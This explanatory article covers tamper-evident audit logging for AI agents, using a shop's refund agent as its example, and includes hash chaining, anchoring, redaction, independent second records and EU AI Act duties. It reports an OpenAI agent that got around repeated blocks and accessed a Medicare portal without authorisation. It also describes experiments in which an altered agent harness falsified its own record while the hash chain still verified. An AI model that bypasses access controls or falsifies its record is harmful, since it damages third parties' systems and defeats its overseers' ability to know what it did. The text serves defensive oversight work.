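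The toy formula is far too weak for real use. It would miss a change from 99 euros to 1,099, which gives the same last three digits.

### Keeping a copy of the last hash elsewhere

Someone with full access to the log can recalculate every hash after the change. In the example, they would store 298 for entry 2 and 114 for entry 3, and the chain would pass every check. The only remaining difference would be that the last hash used to be 744.

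The shop can catch this by anchoring the chain, which means giving the latest hash to somebody who can't alter the log and whose copy the shop can't alter. It could send the hash to its accountant every night. That one hash is enough because it depends on all earlier entries. Somebody can still rewrite entries made since the last anchor, so anchoring more often leaves fewer entries exposed. Anchoring also doesn't stop an attacker who controls the logging software from writing false new entries.

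Where to put the anchor depends on who has to trust it. Bindschaedler and colleagues think storage that doesn't allow overwriting is enough for a company's internal checks. Two companies that have agreed on an auditor can use a timestamping service or a public register of hashes. A blockchain, which many independent computers maintain together, is worth considering when the two sides haven't agreed on anyone they both trust.

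Bindschaedler and colleagues anchor 100 entries at a time. Their software repeatedly combines the entries' hashes in pairs until one hash is left. To show that a particular refund belongs to the batch, the shop would need to hand over only that entry and seven hashes, and could keep the other 99 entries private.

The system adds little delay, storage or expense. In the paper's tests on artificial workloads, the whole system added 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry, and anchoring 100,000 entries on a low-cost blockchain cost $2.30. If the refund agent makes 5,000 tool calls a day and each produces one entry, a year of entries would take up less than a gigabyte and cost about $42 to anchor, with an anchor roughly every half hour.

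### Deleting personal data without breaking the chain

European law often gives customers the right to have their data deleted. If the shop removed the log entries containing that data, the chain would break, and an auditor couldn't tell a lawful deletion from a cover-up.

aiAuthZ stores the personal text in a separate encrypted field. The entry's hash covers the decision and a hash of the text, but not the encrypted field. To delete the text, the software empties the field, marks the entry as redacted and adds a new entry that records the deletion. The old entry stays in place, so the chain still verifies. An auditor can still see that the agent proposed a call and that the policy allowed it, but can no longer read the customer's message.

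This protects the customer only if nobody can guess the text from its hash. Guessing a long complaint is practically impossible, but somebody could find a phone number by hashing every possible number and looking for a match. The shop should add a long random value to each text before hashing it, and delete that value together with the text.

Backups of the log need the same treatment, since they may still contain the encrypted field. One solution is to encrypt each customer's text with a separate random key and then delete the key, which makes every copy unreadable at once. This works only if the software can't derive the key again from a master key.

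### An intact log can still be incomplete

A hash chain protects only the entries that the software wrote. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an invented firm that states "a person approves every external email". The firm's agent log for March is signed and hash-chained, passes every check, and contains three outgoing emails with attachments. The mail gateway, which every external email has to pass through, lists four, so at least one is missing from the log.

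The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that its software doesn't log, the software may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the agent's account. The firm's records contain no approval matching the email. Zhao concludes that nobody can decide whether this email broke the rule until another record shows who sent it.

Zhao also proves the general point. Suppose the agent sends two emails in March, both with approval. In a second version of the month, it also sends a third email without approval, and its software leaves that email out of the log. The log, including its signatures and hashes, is the same in both versions, but the firm's statement is true in the first and false in the second. Anyone who reads only this log has to give the same answer in both cases, so the only answer that is never wrong is "undecidable".

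Anchoring doesn't change this. An anchor fixes the entries that the firm handed over, and those are identical in both versions.

Such a statement is easier to disprove than to support. If the approval records are complete, one email without an approval disproves it. To support it, an auditor needs records from someone else that would have shown any violation. This can be unfair to an honest company, which may have followed its rules every time and still be unable to show it.

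The approval needs an independent record for the same reason. In another of Zhao's examples, the agent's log contains a user's click on "confirm", but the server that issues permissions has no record of an approval for that recipient and attachment. The click shows only that something happened in the agent's own chat window. For the shop's refunds, the approval should come from the system where employees work and include the amount and the card.

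### An agent program that falsified its own record

Zhao cites Dai and colleagues, who tested the problem on real software. They had the harness of aider, a coding agent, calculate a hash chain over its own record, then changed the harness to write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs because the harness had calculated it from the false record.

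The researchers had also kept a second record outside the harness. One part stored every request to the model and every reply, and another stored every program that started and every file that changed. They compared the two records, counting anything found only in the outside record as an omission and anything found only in the harness's record as an invention. The comparison exposed all 14 omissions and all 14 inventions.

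That test was easy because the researchers had planted the errors and knew what to look for. In a harder test, they fixed the comparison rules before the records existed. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and reported no inventions in 84 unaltered records. On an earlier set, it had wrongly flagged 37 of 115 records until they added exceptions, mostly for a run's last tool output, which the harness never sends back to the model. A team that tries this can expect some false alarms at first.

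The comparison also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used research program for coding agents, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several, SWE-agent rejected the reply and didn't record the reply or the rejection. For this or a similar reason, its records were incomplete in 19 of 28 runs, though each looked orderly.

Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for having a second record to compare it with. Dai and colleagues showed readers 115 records with one alteration each. Two of the AI examiners noticed 49% of the alterations. A third noticed 85%, but it also marked 42% of the unaltered records as altered. Groups of three people noticed 37% of the alterations.

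An outside record of the model's messages can also be wrong. In 14 further runs, the researchers changed any failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the harness's record, so both received the false result. A test had failed in 11 of these runs, and the separate record of programs exposed all 11 failures because it included the test program's exit code.

Few companies will find such a second record ready-made. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks, and none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

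### A second record for the refund agent

The shop is better off than most users of coding agents, because other companies already record much of what its agent does. The payment company lists refunds, the mail service lists messages, and the model's provider may store a copy of each exchange with the model. No outside company records address edits or closed accounts, so the shop's database should keep a list of these changes that the team running the agent can't edit.

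Before anyone compares these records, the shop should write down exactly what it wants to show. "Employees approve large refunds" is too vague to check. Zhao asks for the policy and its version, the actions and period, the records and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. For the shop, this could be:

1. Under policy version 12, an employee must approve any refund that takes a customer above 200 euros in 30 days.
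2. The claim covers all refunds by the agent in October 2026.
3. The payment company supplies the list of refunds, and the staff system supplies the approvals.
4. The claim is false if one such refund has no approval in a complete list of approvals. It holds if every such refund has one. If a necessary record is missing, the result is "undecidable".

The third result matters when records are missing. If the shop lost an hour of approval records when it moved to a new server, a refund from that hour with no recorded approval doesn't prove a violation. The shop should report the lost records as a separate fault.

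### The Medicare statistics portal

Even a complete log is useful only if somebody reads it. On 18 June 2026 (early morning on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a portal with statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reported that the agent wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI later mentioned one small test file in an email to the agency that runs the portal.

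According to TechRadar, OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August and notified the agency on 10 September. Discovery took 54 days, and notification took another 30. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that OpenAI explained the second delay as time for "validating and investigating the facts".

OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it reviewed its past records. It began the review after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, and the review covered billions of test and training runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The records from June evidently had enough detail to show, weeks later, which kinds of file the agent had read. Apparently nobody had searched them for this kind of activity before.

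The Australian side was slow too. Jose and Thomas (2026) reported in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach. OpenAI had sent its notification to an inbox for tips from the public, where it went unread for almost 36 hours. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

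The damage seems to have been small, but nobody could know that until someone had read the log. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, as calling the impact "relatively minor", and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

Reading logs late also takes a lot of time. OpenAI had about 50 petabytes of data to go through and expected this to take months, according to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*. Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (2026), citing two people briefed on the matter, reported in *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* that OpenAI was still trying to establish everything its agents had done in late September, two months after it disclosed the Hugging Face incident.

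Albanese said that the portal had repeatedly blocked the agent before it found a way around. A program can check log entries as they arrive and flag any agent that gets a refusal and then reaches the same target by another route. It isn't known whether such a rule would have caught this case, but it costs little to run. In the shop, the same program could flag proposals without a result. The alerts should go to a named employee, with somebody else on duty at weekends.

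### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. In the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 19 requires providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the system. Other laws can set a different period.

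A 2026 amendment changed the timetable. According to Zhao, Article 12 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. The duties to keep logs will have little effect before then, because a system has to record events before anyone can keep its logs.

The refund agent probably isn't a high-risk system, although an agent that decides who may buy on credit could be. Even for high-risk systems, Article 12 doesn't ensure that logs are complete. As Zhao points out, it requires recording but doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. A company could comply even if the only record of what an agent did came from the company's own software.

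More than 100 experts from 13 countries contributed to the guidance from the Singapore meeting. It isn't law, but it covers all kinds of agents. Under it, developers should build logs that record inputs, tool calls, arguments and outcomes, and give users a way to inspect what an agent did for them. The organisation that deploys the agent should protect the log against tampering and set up alerts. If several agents work together, whoever coordinates them is responsible for keeping their logs consistent. The guidance addresses the failure in the Medicare case more directly than a duty to keep logs for six months would.

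### How much to keep

A detailed log is useful to thieves as well as investigators. The refund agent's log contains names, addresses, complaints and photos of people's homes. The log of an agent that runs commands may also contain passwords or API keys, like the log files in Cordon's outage example.

Leaving out a field can make a rule impossible to check, but logging everything creates a second copy of the customer database that more people can read. The shop can decide what to keep by listing the questions it expects to answer from the log. To check the 200-euro rule, an auditor needs a customer number, amounts, dates and approvals, but not the customer's name or the text of the complaint. Checking whether the lamp was really broken requires the photo, but only while the customer or the shop might still dispute the refund.

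The shop could therefore keep decisions and amounts for as long as it keeps its accounts, and delete conversations and photos after six months unless a dispute is open. It should leave passwords and full card numbers out of the log. The employee who reviews a flagged case can see that case. Reading the log in bulk requires a second person's permission and is itself logged.

Storage is a smaller problem for the shop than it was for OpenAI, since the shop's entries are short and photos make up most of the volume. A second record also takes space. In the tests by Dai and colleagues, it needed about 1.08 times the space of the records it checked, but in practice it used 2.78 times their space because two of the harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the researchers kept each version.

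The shop also has to decide what happens when the log fails, for example because the disk is full. If the agent keeps working, its actions during the failure go unrecorded. The enforcement point should refuse calls to issue refunds or close accounts until it can write log entries again. Order lookups can continue for a while, as long as the database keeps its own record of who read what.
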